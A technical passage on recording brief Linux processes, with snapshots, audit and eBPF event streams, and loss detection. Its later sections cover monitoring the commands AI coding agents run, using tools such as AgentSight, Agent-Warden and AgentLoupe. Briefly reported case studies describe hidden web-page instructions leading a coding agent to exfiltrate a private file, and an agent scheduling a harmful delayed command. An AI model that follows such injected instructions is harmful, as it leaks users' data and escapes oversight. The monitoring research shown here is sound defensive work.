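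Filtering can reduce the load further if it happens early enough. Houssel and colleagues ran two identical containers and recorded process creation in only one. The overhead was 0.45% when the kernel ran the eBPF program only for that container, and 0.85% when the program ran for both and discarded the unwanted events itself. When the collector discarded them instead, the overhead was 1.66% and twice as many records passed through the buffer, so filtering in the collector does not help prevent the buffer from filling.

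A recorder can avoid the buffer by keeping only totals in the kernel. *uringscope* (2026), a tool for studying a fast Linux interface for reading and writing data, does this by default. Otherwise, at a million operations a second, it would have to send at least two million records a second to its collector, which would itself be a heavy workload. An administrator could learn from the totals that 500 processes had started, but not that one of them was the helper.

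### Detecting a loss

An event stream can show that some of its events are missing, but snapshots can't show which processes they missed, or whether they missed any. Two process listings taken a minute apart look the same whether no processes started and exited between them or a thousand did.

Linux audit counts the records it loses, and `auditctl -s` prints the count. Suppose an administrator saves this count every minute. If it is the same at 12:00:00 and 12:01:00, the kernel's queue did not overflow in between. If the rules cover the helper and the log has no record of it from that minute, the helper probably didn't run then. If the count rose by 300, a missing record is much weaker evidence that the helper didn't run.

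The count of lost records doesn't show which records are missing or how many events they came from, since one exec can produce five records. The 14,407 lost records in Elastic's sample could be all the records of about 2,900 execs, or one record from each of 14,407 execs. In the second case, every process would still appear in the log, though some entries would lack the arguments and others the process number.

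The count also does not show why records were lost. A comment in the kernel's source code, in a copy on TOMOYO's site, lists several ways that audit can lose records, including a memory shortage, a limit on records per second, and a full queue. A larger queue helps only with the last of these.

Administrators who make processes wait rather than drop events need a different measure. A contributor to the Linux Audit mailing list explained in 2020 that a full queue doesn't prove that processes are waiting, because it may fill often and drain quickly. The kernel therefore also adds up the time that processes have spent waiting. Grubb, in *audit_reset_backlog_wait_time_actual(3)*, recommends clearing this total from time to time so that administrators can see whether waiting has returned after they change the queue size. For lost events, the mailing-list contributor watches how fast the count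 is rising, since a large count may date from an incident weeks ago.

The author of an eBPF tool has to write the code that counts lost events. When an eBPF program tries to reserve space in a full ring buffer, it gets an error, and it can increment a counter each time. *uringscope* reports these drops alongside its other results. If a tool ignores the error, its log has gaps that look like quiet periods.

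Sequence numbers help locate lost records. If a collector receives records 5207 and 5211 from the same source, three are missing, and the times of the two it received show roughly when the loss occurred. The process events connector numbers its notices separately for each processor, so a listener has to check each processor's sequence separately. A gap appears only if the sender assigns the number before the record is lost. If a full queue rejects a record before it has a number, the sequence has no gap, and only a loss counter shows the loss.

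Some losses escape both methods. Trail of Bits describes rare cases in which the kernel doesn't run an eBPF program when it should. One type of attachment, which runs the program when a kernel function returns, can follow only a limited number of calls at once. The program doesn't run for calls beyond that limit, so it can't count the events it misses.

Records can also disappear after auditd has received them, and the kernel's lost count doesn't include these losses. With SUSE's default settings, auditd stops logging if the disk is full. It also keeps only five log files of 8 MB each and deletes the oldest to make room. At 850 bytes a record, the five files hold fewer than 50,000 records. A machine logging 12,000 system calls a second would replace them all in about four seconds, and one logging only 50 execs a second would take about 15 minutes.

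An administrator can measure the loss rate across the whole chain, from the kernel to the disk, as Houssel and colleagues did, by running a harmless command 1,000 times during a busy period and counting its entries in the final log. This test needs no counters, but its result applies only to that load and that type of event. Once a loss is known, listing the processes again can recover those that are still running, but the helper would already have exited.

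## Using snapshots and event streams together

An event stream on its own doesn't show which processes are running. It has no start record for a shell that was already open when recording began, and if an exit event is lost, the process seems to keep running until Linux reuses its process ID.

A recorder that lost 0.16% of exit events, the loss rate Zhao and colleagues measured for eAudit's log data, would add about 290 false entries an hour to its list of running processes on Gregg's search server. A process listing can correct both false and missing entries, because it shows what is running regardless of which events reached the log.

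### The joining procedure

A monitoring program can build a table of processes from both records in five steps.

1. Subscribe to process events and store them as they arrive.
2. Take a baseline snapshot, which lists the processes that already exist.
3. Put the listed processes in the table, then add the stored fork and exec events. If an event and a table entry have the same process number and start time, they describe the same process.
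4. Apply the exit events, including any that arrived during the listing.
5. Take another listing at intervals and compare it with the table.

The program has to subscribe to the event stream before it takes its listing. The table below compares the two orders. In the third column, the program lists processes at 0 ms and subscribes at 200 ms. In the fourth, it subscribes at 0 ms and lists them at 200 ms.

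| Time | What happens | Listing first | Subscription first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | A backup that has run for half an hour ends | The backup seems to run forever | The exit event shows that it ended |
| 100 ms | A web server starts and runs for weeks | No record | A fork event and a listing entry, which the program merges |
| 150 ms | A command starts and runs for 40 ms | No record | Fork, exec and exit events |

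On a large machine, the gap can be longer than this, because the listing itself can take half a second or more.

The program handles exit events after merging the listing into the table for a similar reason. A process may end just after the program has read its `/proc` entry. If the program handled the exit event immediately, it would find nothing in the table to remove, and the merge would then add a process that had already ended.

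The start time is needed as well as the process number because Linux reuses the numbers. One participant in osquery (2020), a discussion among users of that tool, noted that some security products pair the two for this reason. LLNL's *Tables defined in the Standard View Collection (stdview)*, from a US national laboratory, lists an identifier calculated from the machine's name, the process number and the start time. On Linux, the start times can't be matched exactly, because a listing gives them in hundredths of a second and events are usually more precise. Cybereason's *Process Cache* describes a table inside the kernel that needs only the process number. The code that updates the table runs as part of each fork and exit, so it handles an exit before Linux can reuse the number.

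When the program lists the processes again, it may find four kinds of difference.

| Difference | Likely cause | What the listing can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| A process is in the listing but not in the table | Lost start event | Programs it ran earlier; its original parent, if that has exited |
| A process is in the table but not in the listing | Lost exit event | The exact time it ended, and its exit code |
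| The number is the same but the start time differs | Lost exit event for the old process and lost start event for the new one | When the old process ended, and any others that used the number in between |
| The process is the same but the program differs | Lost exec event | When it loaded the program, and any it ran in between |

Before comparing the listing with its table, the program should process the events that were already queued when it took the listing. Otherwise, a process that has just started will look like one whose start event was lost. If the helper's fork, exec and exit events are all missing, re-listing can't reveal the loss, because no later listing will differ from the table.

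### Keeping exited processes in memory

Velociraptor, a tool for investigating and monitoring many machines at once, uses both snapshots and event streams. According to Velociraptor's *process_tracker*, the tracker runs one query that lists all processes at intervals and another that supplies live updates. The version in Velociraptor's *Linux.Events.TrackProcesses* lists processes every 60 seconds and gets its updates from eBPF exec and exit events.

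The tracker keeps processes in memory after they exit. Suppose the helper starts a second program in the background, and that program opens a network connection five seconds later. The helper has exited by then, but the tracker can still supply its name and command line and trace the chain back to the shell. Gittins's *Linux.Events.EBPFEnriched* uses the tracker this way to add the command line and parent to other events.

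By default, the tracker holds 10,000 records, and older ones expire. Gregg's search server would fill that space in 200 seconds. The default settings also send only the tracker's statistics to the central server, not each start and exit. Unless an administrator turns on full forwarding, the helper's record exists only on the machine where it ran. The tracker gives good context for recent events, but an investigator who arrives the next day may find nothing.

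The Linux query doesn't request fork events, so it has no start record for the copied shell in `(echo on > settings.conf)`. It also uses the exec time as the start time, whereas a listing gives the fork time. These are a millisecond apart for the helper, but hours apart if a user types `exec helper settings.conf` in a shell that has been open all day. A program that matched strictly on start time would then count one process as two. docs.rs' *proc cache.rs*, part of a small open-source tool, avoids the first problem by starting from a `/proc` snapshot, taking parents from fork events, and filling in command names from exec events.

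Velociraptor also has a version of the tracker for Windows that uses only listings, taken every 60 seconds by default. It needs no other software, but it would almost always miss the helper.

### Leaving the join to the user

osquery has separate tables for snapshots and events. The `processes` table lists what is running when a query arrives, and `process_events` contains program starts that osquery stored as they happened. In a sample record in osquery's documentation, the program `curl` started nine seconds before osquery wrote the record to its log, so it could have exited long before and still appeared.

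According to an older version of osquery's *process auditing* documentation, the events table records process creation but not exits. A user therefore also has to check `processes` to see whether a recorded process is still running.

Finding a parent also takes both tables, since the parent may be running or may have exited. DefenderDB's *process event parents macos* gives a query that looks for each new process's parent in `processes` and `process_events`, then looks for the grandparent by three routes. Such joins are easy to get wrong. The route meant for a grandparent that has exited looks in `processes`, apparently by mistake, so it finds the grandparent only if it is still running. The query also matches on process number alone, so a reused number could produce the wrong parent.

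The events table also has a size limit, which osquery's documentation gives as 1,000 events by default. Beyond that, osquery starts to discard events. At 50 process starts a second, the table would reach the limit in 20 seconds, and a query that runs once a minute could miss two-thirds of the starts. An example command in the same documentation raises the limit to 50,000, which would be enough for nearly 17 minutes at that rate.

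### Resuming from a version number

Kubernetes clients list first and subscribe afterwards without the gap in the timeline above. A client asks a central server for a list of pods, then for a stream of changes, called a watch. According to Kubernetes' API documentation, the list comes with a version number, such as 10245, and the client requests every change after 10245. If a pod starts between the two requests, the server has stored that change and sends it when the watch begins, but Linux has no equivalent for processes.

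However, the server's history covers only the last five minutes by default with the usual database, etcd 3. Suppose a client loses its connection at 12:00:00, and a pod starts at 12:02:00 and runs for six seconds, as Khan's did. If the client reconnects at 12:04:00, it receives the pod's creation and deletion events. If it reconnects at 12:10:00, the server returns the error `410 Gone`, and the client has to clear its stored copy, list the pods again and start a new watch. The new list doesn't include the pod, so the client misses it, just as it would have by polling.

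Re-listing also loses details of pods the client already knew about. If one disappeared while the client was disconnected, the client library marks the deletion as `DeletedFinalStateUnknown`. According to a comment in the library's source code, in a copy on NetApp's site, the client may not notice such a deletion until it lists again. The client then has only the last state it received, which may not include how the pod ended. If another pod has taken the same name, the client may see an update instead of a deletion and a creation. NetApp's *shared informer* recommends comparing the unique identifiers of the old and new objects to detect this.

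Short-lived objects have also exposed a mistake in how the library joined the two records, and GitHub's *Automated cherry pick of #115620* describes the fix. A client received an object's creation event, lost its watch and listed again while that event was still in its queue. If the object no longer existed by then, the new list didn't include it, but the client never generated a deletion and kept the object in its records. Comparing a process listing with the table before processing the queued events carries the same risk.

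Two newer features make it easier to join the snapshot to the event stream. The server can send bookmarks, which give the version up to which a client has received every change. A client that has received no changes for a while then still has a recent point to resume from, though the server doesn't guarantee to send bookmarks. The server can also deliver the initial list through the watch, as a series of creation events followed by a bookmark, so the client has only one stream to read.

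Missed events seem to be rare in practice. A contributor to the K8s API Machinery SIG mailing list, where Kubernetes developers discuss this part of the system, could recall only one recent bug of that kind. The contributor wrote that periodic resynchronisation did more to compensate for faults in the programs that use the events than for missed events.

### Counting forks

Linux counts every process and thread it creates after boot, and any user can read the total on the `processes` line of `/proc/stat`. If the total is 812,400 at 12:00:00 and 813,012 at 12:01:00, the kernel created 612 processes and threads in that minute. If the log has only 600, then 12 are missing from it, and the helper could be one of them. The total doesn't include names, parents or creation times.

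The comparison works only if the log counts the same things. An audit rule on execve leaves out threads and forks without an exec, so its total would be lower even if no events were lost. To use this check, a recorder has to count new threads, though it doesn't have to keep a full record of each.

A similar calculation gives the number of exits the log should contain. If 700 processes and threads existed at the start of the minute and 705 at the end, and the kernel created 612 in between, then 700 + 612 − 705 = 607 must have ended. If the log has 600 exits, seven are missing.

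The kernel's total doesn't depend on the recorder, so it can reveal losses that the recorder's own loss counter misses, such as the cases Trail of Bits describes in which the kernel fails to run an eBPF program. Netdata's *eBPF Processes* describes a collector that monitors process and thread creation, but it uses eBPF, so it is a less independent check on an eBPF recorder.

Process numbers can narrow the search a little. Linux normally assigns them in ascending order, so if the log has processes 4100 and 4102 but not 4101, something probably took 4101 between the other two starts. It may have been a thread, and the gap doesn't show which program ran.

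### Scans triggered by file activity

Breuker's *pspy* is a compromise between polling and events. It scans `/proc` when file activity suggests a process has just started. Most programs open shared libraries under `/usr` as they start, and Linux lets ordinary users request notifications when this happens. The tool also scans at regular intervals in case it misses a notification.

The helper opens its libraries soon after the exec, when it still has nearly all of its remaining 39 milliseconds to run. A scan of a server with 400 processes takes only about 6 milliseconds, so the tool would probably catch the helper.

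In the sample output on *pspy*'s GitHub page, a scheduled job changes a user's password every minute. The tool, running without special privileges, lists all nine processes numbered 20 to 28, and one line contains the whole command, including the new password. But three of the nine are listed without a command, presumably because they had exited or not yet loaded a program when the tool read their details.

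A program that opens no file in a watched directory triggers no scan, and a very short-lived one can exit before the scan reaches it. Breuker warns in the description that there is "no guarantee you won't miss one", and reports good results from experiments but gives no capture rate.

### What snapshots do better

A creation event describes a process before it has done any work, while a snapshot can show what has happened to it since. Tenzir's *processes*, the documentation for one listing tool, lists fields for peak memory, swap use, the number of open files and the processor time so far. An administrator whose server is running out of memory needs these figures for the current processes, and a complete log of starts wouldn't supply them.

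Snapshots can also reveal changes inside a process that has been running for a long time. Some malicious software inserts code into the memory of an existing process, which produces no creation event. Velociraptor's *Digging into process memory* (2021) describes how to search the memory of running processes for known patterns of such code.

Snapshots are also easier to collect than event streams. On most Linux machines any user can run `ps`, while audit rules, the process events connector and eBPF recorders normally require administrative rights.

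Listings taken every minute are enough to show when a service that runs for months was running, to within a minute. The event stream may contain only the service's start, and auditd may have deleted that record to make room for newer ones, but the next listing will include the service however long ago it started.

### Remnants in memory

If no recorder was running, a copy of the machine's memory may still contain traces of the helper. When a process exits, the kernel frees the memory holding its record but often doesn't erase it. *From RAM to revelation* (2026) describes searching a Windows memory image for the four-character tags that mark such records, instead of following the kernel's list of running processes. For processes that are still running, Velociraptor's developers consider an ordinary process listing more reliable than a memory image.

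In *The impact of Microsoft Windows pool allocation strategies on memory forensics*, Schuster (2008) measured how long records of ended processes stay in memory. He started 100 processes on a Windows XP virtual machine with little else running, ended them all, and searched copies of the machine's memory for their records. He then repeated the test with a program that caused more file activity.

| Time after the last exit | Records found | With more file activity |
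|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 97 | 93 |
| 1 minute | 97 | 88 |
| 5 to 60 minutes | 93 | 88 |
| 24 hours | 90 | 88 |

These are close to the best possible results. All 100 processes were alive at once, so each had its own place in memory, and few new processes started afterwards. In another test, Schuster ended three processes and started a fourth. Each time he ran the test, Windows put the new process's record where the record of the last process to end had been. A hundred brief commands that run one after another could therefore leave only one remnant.

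The tool that copies the memory can destroy the evidence in the same way. Schuster began the study because he had run a program that hides processes, immediately copied the machine's memory, and found no record of the program, probably because the copying tool's own record had replaced it. Microsoft has since changed how Windows manages this memory, so the XP figures may not apply to current versions.

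Traces of a process can survive ordinary attempts to remove them. In *A Forensic Audit of the Tor Browser Bundle* (2019), the experimenters closed the browser, deleted it and logged out, but a memory image still contained its process ID and its start and end times.

On Linux, the result depends on which memory manager the kernel uses for such records. Case, Marziale and colleagues (2010), in *Treasure and tragedy in kmem_cache mining for live forensics investigation*, recovered the names, process numbers, users, start times and running times of exited processes. They could not reliably link a process to its memory or recover the names of the files it had open. With the older memory manager, SLAB, more than half of the stored records could be free and available for recovery, but with its replacement, SLUB, there could be as few as three or four free records. Case (2013), in *MoVP II*, found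 the method highly effective on Android phones because all the versions tested used SLAB. Linux removed SLAB in 2024, so a current machine is likely to hold few remnants.

A remnant may also come from a process that ran before the machine last started, since Savchenko, Ottmann and Freiling (2024) found that much of a virtual machine's memory commonly survives a reboot. The process's recorded start time helps determine whether it did. Finding the helper's record in the image is good evidence that the helper ran, but failing to find it is almost no evidence that it didn't.

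### Matching questions to records

| Question | Most useful record | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| What is running now, and what memory and files is it using? | Snapshot | Omits processes that have exited |
| Did the helper run at 12:00:20? | Creation events | A missing record proves little unless the loss counters and fork count show no gap |
| Which processes were alive at 12:00:20? | Baseline snapshot plus events up to that time | Lost exits add false entries until the next listing |
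| Which process started the helper? | Creation event | The parent's name may require an earlier event or the baseline snapshot |
| Was a service running throughout last week? | Periodic snapshots | Can miss a brief stop, unless the start time has changed |
| How many processes and threads started? | Kernel fork count | Doesn't identify them |
| Did the log miss any starts? | Fork count compared with the log | Shows how many, but not which |
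| What ran before anyone was recording, and has since exited? | Memory image | Remnants may last a day or disappear at once |

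## Recording the brief commands that AI agents run

If an AI agent starts the helper, an investigator can also check the agent program's own log, but that log may omit processes that a script starts.

### From tool call to process

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to turn on a setting, and the model requests the command `./update.sh`, a script that calls the helper. The steps are as follows.

1. The agent program receives a reply from the model that contains the command `./update.sh`.
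2. It passes the command to a shell.
3. The shell forks, and the child loads a second shell to run the script.
4. The second shell forks, and its child loads the helper, which changes `settings.conf` and exits 40 milliseconds later.
5. The script ends, and the agent program sends its output to the model.

Agent programs differ in how they handle step 2. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for giving Claude models access to a shell, describes an application that keeps one shell open for all the model's commands. Claude Code, according to Anthropic, runs each command in a separate process. Built-in commands such as `echo on > settings.conf` produce no creation event in a shell that is already open. If the agent program instead starts a new shell with the command as an argument, the exec record for that shell contains the whole command.

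The agent's log covers steps 1 and 5. Elastic's *Claude Code* lists the events that Claude Code can export, including one for each tool call that records the call's parameters, its duration and whether it succeeded. In the example, that event would contain `./update.sh` and a duration of perhaps 50 milliseconds, but not the helper.

The helper could appear in the same trace only if it reported its own activity. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can give each shell command an identifier for the current trace, so that a program with built-in tracing can attach its entries to the right tool call. Claude Code doesn't pass the program the destination for those entries, so Anthropic advises users to set it in the command itself. Ordinary utilities such as `grep` have no built-in tracing, so they never appear.

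### How many processes, and how long they last

Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, describe a session in which the developer saw a single response while the kernel recorded 64 execs in 10 seconds. In that time, the agent went through its loop five times, starting a new shell each time. They describe only this one session, and they work for Sysdig, which sells this kind of monitoring.

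Hong (2026), in *AgentLens*, gives broader counts from ten agent frameworks (software for building and running agents) on the same 11 programming tasks. Hong sampled each run's resource use at intervals and also traced kernel events to catch the short-lived processes that fell between samples.

| Framework | Median execs per tool call |
|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 117.2 |
| SWE-agent | 51.6 |
| SmoLAgents | 15.2 |
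| AutoGen | 10.7 |
| CAMEL | 3.0 |

The number of tool calls is therefore a poor guide to the number of processes. MetaGPT's figure is 39 times CAMEL's on the same tasks. SWE-agent started a median of 724.5 processes per run.

These counts are approximate. Hong also reports a median of 181.5 errors per SWE-agent run. If each error was a failed tool call, 51.6 execs per call would give more than 9,000 execs, far more than 724.5 processes could plausibly produce. The two counts probably use different definitions. The exec counts may also include failed attempts, as execsnoop's counts do.

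An agent program can start processes without any tool call. *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times*, by grith, another company that sells agent monitoring, describes a test in which the only task was to reply "ok". Claude Code started a median of 4 processes, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex started 111. About 96 of Codex's processes ran the same command, which reports the Linux version. A log of tool calls would include none of these processes. The test used five runs per agent on one machine, so the numbers may differ elsewhere.

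Hong's timings show how short the commands can be. The last two columns apply the capture formula to each median.

| Command | Median duration | Polling every 1 s | Every 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grep`, which searches text | 2.9 ms | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| `python`, which runs Python programs | 40.7 ms | 4% | 0.07% |
| `pip`, which installs Python packages | 4.2 s | 100% | 7% |

The running example's 40-millisecond helper runs for about as long as a typical `python` call in Hong's tests, but the median `python` call took about 30 milliseconds in MetaGPT and 333 in LangGraph.

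Everyday use has a similar mix of many short calls and a few long ones. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex over roughly eight months. In Claude Code, 70% of calls took less than a second, but they made up less than 1% of the time spent on tools. Calls longer than a minute made up 4.9% of calls and 92% of the time. A snapshot taken at a random moment during a tool call would therefore usually fall within a long call. Some long calls, such as questions to the user, don't involve a command.

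Even these times can overstate how long a command ran, because they may include waiting for permission. Codex logs both the total time and the execution time. For its main command tool, Zhu and colleagues report totals that average 1.9 seconds per call, including 0.66 seconds of execution. The execution figure omits part of some long commands, because Codex can return from the call while the command is still running and then wait for it with a different tool.

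One command can also contain several programs. SyFI's *TraceLab*, the project's data page, analyses the text of 423,280 shell commands and finds an average of 5.62 programs per command for Claude Code and 1.53 for Codex. The page counts every `echo` as a process, but `echo` is normally built into the shell, and leaving it out reduces Claude Code's average to about 4.2. But the text doesn't show the processes that a program itself starts, as a test runner does, or how many times a loop repeats.

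The agent's log can't supply the lifetimes of these programs either, because it records only one duration per command and about 84% of Claude Code's shell commands contain more than one program. In single-program commands, SyFI found that `grep`, `ls` and `sed` took from a few to a few tens of milliseconds, which agrees with Hong's kernel measurements.

Cui and colleagues plot the lifespans of processes during an agent's run in *Agent-Warden*. Lifespans vary widely in the plot, but the paper gives no median or other summary to compare with these figures.

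### Joining process events to model traffic

Recording process starts would show that a helper process ran, but not which request from the model led to it. AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both process starts and the agent's exchanges with the model, and links them. One eBPF program copies the agent's messages to and from the model at the functions that encrypt and decrypt them, where the text is readable. Another records execs, file openings and network connections. It tracks forks and execs to identify the agent's descendants, and passes on events only from them and the agent itself.

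AgentSight then looks for three kinds of connection between a reply and a process:

- the process descends from the agent
- it acts within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply
- its arguments contain a file name, address or command from the reply

In the running example, all three connections link the reply to the exec of `./update.sh`. The helper's arguments don't appear in the reply, but the helper is a descendant of the agent and starts within the time window. If the script waited a minute before calling the helper, only the ancestry would remain, which would link the helper to the agent but not to a particular request.

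Matching by time can also link events from separate agents. grith first selected its log entries by clock time, and so attributed another session's network lookups to the agent under test. It corrected this by following the session's identifier instead.

To measure AgentSight's overhead, Zheng, Yu and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the running time when the agent studied a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a program, an average of 2.9%. The overhead is probably small, but 2.9% is only a rough estimate, because three runs are too few to measure such small differences when the agent may take a different route each time. In the *AgentCgroup* tests, Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code three times on one task, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds.

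The *AgentSight* paper also includes three case studies. In one, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send out a private file, and AgentSight connected the page to the transfer. It reduced 521 events to 37 by merging related ones. In another, it detected an agent repeating a failed search. In the third and largest, six Claude Code agents worked as a team on one project, and the 3,153 merged events showed agents waiting for one another because they were using the same files.

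One merged event can represent many original ones, so the 3,153 events are not a count of processes. Zheng and colleagues had no independent count of the six agents' actions, so the test doesn't show what share of the agents' processes AgentSight recorded. They filter events in the kernel partly to avoid losing data, but don't report whether any data were lost.

Users of AgentSight should also check which kind of record they are getting. According to eunomia-bpf's *AgentSight*, the documentation for a later release, its live display uses process snapshots and the agent's own session files if it doesn't have permission to run eBPF programs. The display would then almost always miss the helper. Capturing the model's messages can fail separately, because Claude Code contains its own copy of the encryption code. A probe on the system's copy would capture nothing from Claude Code, so AgentSight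 has to find the agent's program file and attach the probe there.

### Marks that pass through files

AgentSight follows only the agent's descendants, but a file can carry the effects of a command to an unrelated process. Suppose the helper writes `settings.conf`, and an hour later a backup script that the agent didn't start reads it. Agent-Warden is designed to connect the two. It marks the agent's process and passes the mark on according to four rules:

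1. A new process inherits its parent's mark, and keeps it when it loads another program.
2. A marked process that writes to a file marks the file.
3. A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
4. A marked process that exits marks its parent.

Cui and colleagues write the current marks as a row of zeros and ones, τ, with one entry for each process and file. Each event has a matrix C with a single 1, whose row is the source and whose column is the destination. The new marks are

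τ′ = τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C)

where ⊗ is matrix multiplication with "and" and "or" in place of times and plus, and ∨ is "or". The destination becomes marked if the source already is, and existing marks stay. In practice, the eBPF program updates one entry and doesn't build the matrix.

The fourth rule is for brief processes. Suppose the backup script starts `cat`, a utility that prints a file, to read `settings.conf`. The third rule marks `cat`, but the script receives the text through a pipe, which Agent-Warden doesn't track. When `cat` exits, the fourth rule marks the script too. Otherwise, the script and anything it wrote would remain unmarked.

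This rule can also mark too many processes, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, because it marks a parent even if the parent ignores the child's output. If the original parent has already exited, the rule can mark the process that adopted the child, such as systemd, the program that starts most services on a Linux machine. Under the first rule, every process that systemd started afterwards would then inherit the mark, and the marks would no longer distinguish the agent's activity from other activity on the machine.

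Agent-Warden can store its marks in a table indexed by process number, but it then has to delete entries when processes end. Its other method attaches each mark to the kernel's record of the process, so the mark disappears with that record and can't pass to a later process with the same number.

The main test was a fixed sequence much like the backup example. An agent started a script that wrote a file and renamed it, and an independent script then read the file with `cat`. Cui and colleagues ran this 30 times with each storage method on each of two machines, one with an AMD desktop processor and one with an ARM processor. They checked the results by hand and found every expected connection in all 120 runs. For one method on one machine, 30 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The sequence also involved only a few processes, so it put little load on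 the buffer.

Cui and colleagues also examined a trace of the same sequence from Langfuse, a platform that records model calls and tool calls. The trace included the agent's own activity but not the independent script or its link to the agent through the file. This follows from Langfuse's design, because it records what participating programs send it, and the script sent nothing. Agent-Warden doesn't record the prompts and replies that Langfuse stores. Cui and colleagues compared only what the two tools record, and left out speed because the tools do different jobs.

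To measure Agent-Warden's overhead, they used a synthetic workload that repeated process starts and file operations 1,000 times, and ran it in 90 rounds.

| Machine | Marks in a table | Marks attached to kernel records |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.2% ± 1.2 | 1.1% ± 1.4 |
| ARM | 3.5% ± 0.4 | 3.5% ± 0.4 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations. On the AMD machine, the variation between rounds was larger than the average overhead. That machine finished the workload in 1.57 seconds, so it started more than 600 processes a second. The workload would have been a good test for lost events, because the true number of processes was known, but Cui and colleagues report only time and processor use.

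### One label for each model interaction

Agent-Warden's mark shows that an agent influenced a process, but not which of the agent's requests was responsible. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a numbered label instead. When its eBPF program detects a new prompt on its way to the model, it assigns the next number to the thread that sent the prompt. Child processes inherit the number, and files and network connections can carry it to other processes.

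Suppose the reply to prompt 17 leads the agent to schedule the helper to run in an hour, and the agent then exits. The file keeps label 17 even if the process that changed it lived for only milliseconds. When the system's scheduler later reads the file and starts the helper, the helper receives the label from the file, although it doesn't descend from the agent and starts long after AgentSight's time window has closed.

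A new prompt gets a new number even if the agent has just read a file marked with an old one. AgentLoupe links the two numbers, which keeps the requests separate while still recording that one influenced the other.

Bao and colleagues tested two cases that cross process or session boundaries. In the first, an agent scheduled a harmful command that ran after a delay. In the second, one session left an instruction in a file, and a later session read and followed it. AgentLoupe traced both back to the original interaction. The logs had 165 and 126 entries, and each case involved five model interactions.

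Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would miss both connections. This follows from its design, but they leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work. Two successful cases show that AgentLoupe's method can work, but they acknowledge that they haven't measured how often it applies a label wrongly or fails to apply one.

They did compare the running times of the two systems, using Claude Code and averaging five runs.

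| Task | No monitoring | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 167.1 s | 174.7 s (+4.5%) | 174.7 s (+4.5%) |
| Writing code | 100.4 s | 102.9 s (+2.5%) | 108.4 s (+8.0%) |
| Compiling a program | 23.0 s | 23.4 s (+1.7%) | 24.8 s (+7.7%) |

AgentSight's average overhead here is again 2.9%, which makes the earlier estimate more credible, although the figures for individual tasks differ. AgentLoupe's overhead was higher when it had to follow labels through many file operations. With labelling turned off, it added 1.7% to the repository task and no measurable overhead to compiling.

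### Lost events and hundreds of agents

These trials support recording agents' commands as events, with an overhead of a few per cent on a machine running one agent. They don't show how complete the records are. None of the three papers counts lost events, although AgentLoupe flags model messages that it captured only in part. None of the researchers ran a polling tool alongside their system, so the evidence that events catch more of an agent's processes than polling comes from the measured lifetimes and from tests with other programs, such as those in *ExecWeave*.

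The largest trial had six agents, but a big server could run hundreds. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng and colleagues estimated that a machine with 128 GB of memory has room for 32 to 64 agents if each reserves enough for its peak use. Hong's server had 12 times as much memory, enough for about 400 to 800 agents by the same estimate.

Hong's SWE-agent runs started about one process every two seconds. At that rate, 500 agents would start 250 processes a second. Recording a fork, exec and exit for each would produce 750 records a second, well below the 12,000 a second that the example collector can handle. A recorder that also logged file activity might produce far more. At eAudit's 82 entries for each run of `echo`, it would produce 20,500 a second, which is more than the collector can handle.

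Bursts of new processes could overwhelm even a recorder of process starts and exits. In grith's test, about half of Codex's version checks came within the first second. If 500 Codex sessions started together and the machine could keep up, they would start about 24,000 processes in that second and produce 72,000 records. The example's 8,000-record buffer would fill in 0.13 seconds. An operator can check for overflow by repeating the harmless-command test with many agents at once.

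## Recording agent instances that live for seconds

A complete record of process starts would include the helper and its parent, but it might not show which agent instance asked for the helper. Several instances can share one process, and some run on a provider's servers with no process on the user's machine. The local kernel can't record the start of such an instance, so that record has to come from the orchestrator, the software that starts agent instances, gives them tasks and collects their results.

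### Instances without a process of their own

An agent instance is mostly data: a task, the text exchanged with the model so far, and a list of tools the model may use. A program that already runs one instance can start another by adding a second conversation to its memory, without calling fork or exec.

A Claude Code agent can run in its own process or share an existing one. Anthropic says its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents into other programs, runs Claude Code as a child process. The kernel therefore issues a creation event for it. But Claude Code can also run members of an agent team inside its existing process, which Anthropic calls "in-process" teammates, and a process recorder does not record their starts.

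OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for viewing what agents did on its platform, includes a recorded session in which the main agent worked for 97 seconds. It started two subagents (instances that handle part of another agent's task), which lasted 24 and 21 seconds. The first subagent ran a command. The second only fetched two documents, so even a perfect process recorder on the machine that ran the commands would miss it. Listing the active instances every 60 seconds would have a 40% chance of catching the first subagent and a 35% chance of catching the second.

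### What a start record contains

In the running example, suppose an orchestrator starts an instance at 12:00:17, and the instance runs the helper at 12:00:20 and finishes at 12:00:25. Listings at 12:00:00 and 12:01:00 miss both the instance and the helper. A start record would contain the following:

| Field | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | `inst-0412`, never reused | Which later records belong to this instance |
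| Parent | `inst-0007`, which a named user started | Who or what asked for it |
| Task | "Turn on the setting in settings.conf" | What it was supposed to do |
| Model | Name and exact version | Which model chose its actions |
| Credentials | Write access to the project, through the account `build` | What it was able to reach |
| Time | 12:00:17 | When it could first have acted |

The credentials field should name the account and its permissions but not the password or key, since many people may be able to read the log. It also can't replace the parent field. Anthropic points out that when an application serves many people through one account, Claude Code's telemetry records the application's account by default, and the developer has to add the identity of the person who made the request.

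If the instance has its own process, the orchestrator should also record the machine and the process number, so that an investigator can match the start record to the helper's chain of parent processes. If several instances share a process, the process number doesn't distinguish them, so the orchestrator has to record which instance made each tool call.

A start record can also go out of date. Anthropic describes an event that Claude Code logs when a subagent finishes. The event has separate fields for the configured model and the model that produced the final response, because Claude Code can switch models partway through. During the mathematics run described below, OpenAI switched a whole group of agents to a newer version of its model and moved agents from one problem to another. The orchestrator therefore needs to write another record, the counterpart of an exec record, whenever an instance's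 model, task or permissions change.

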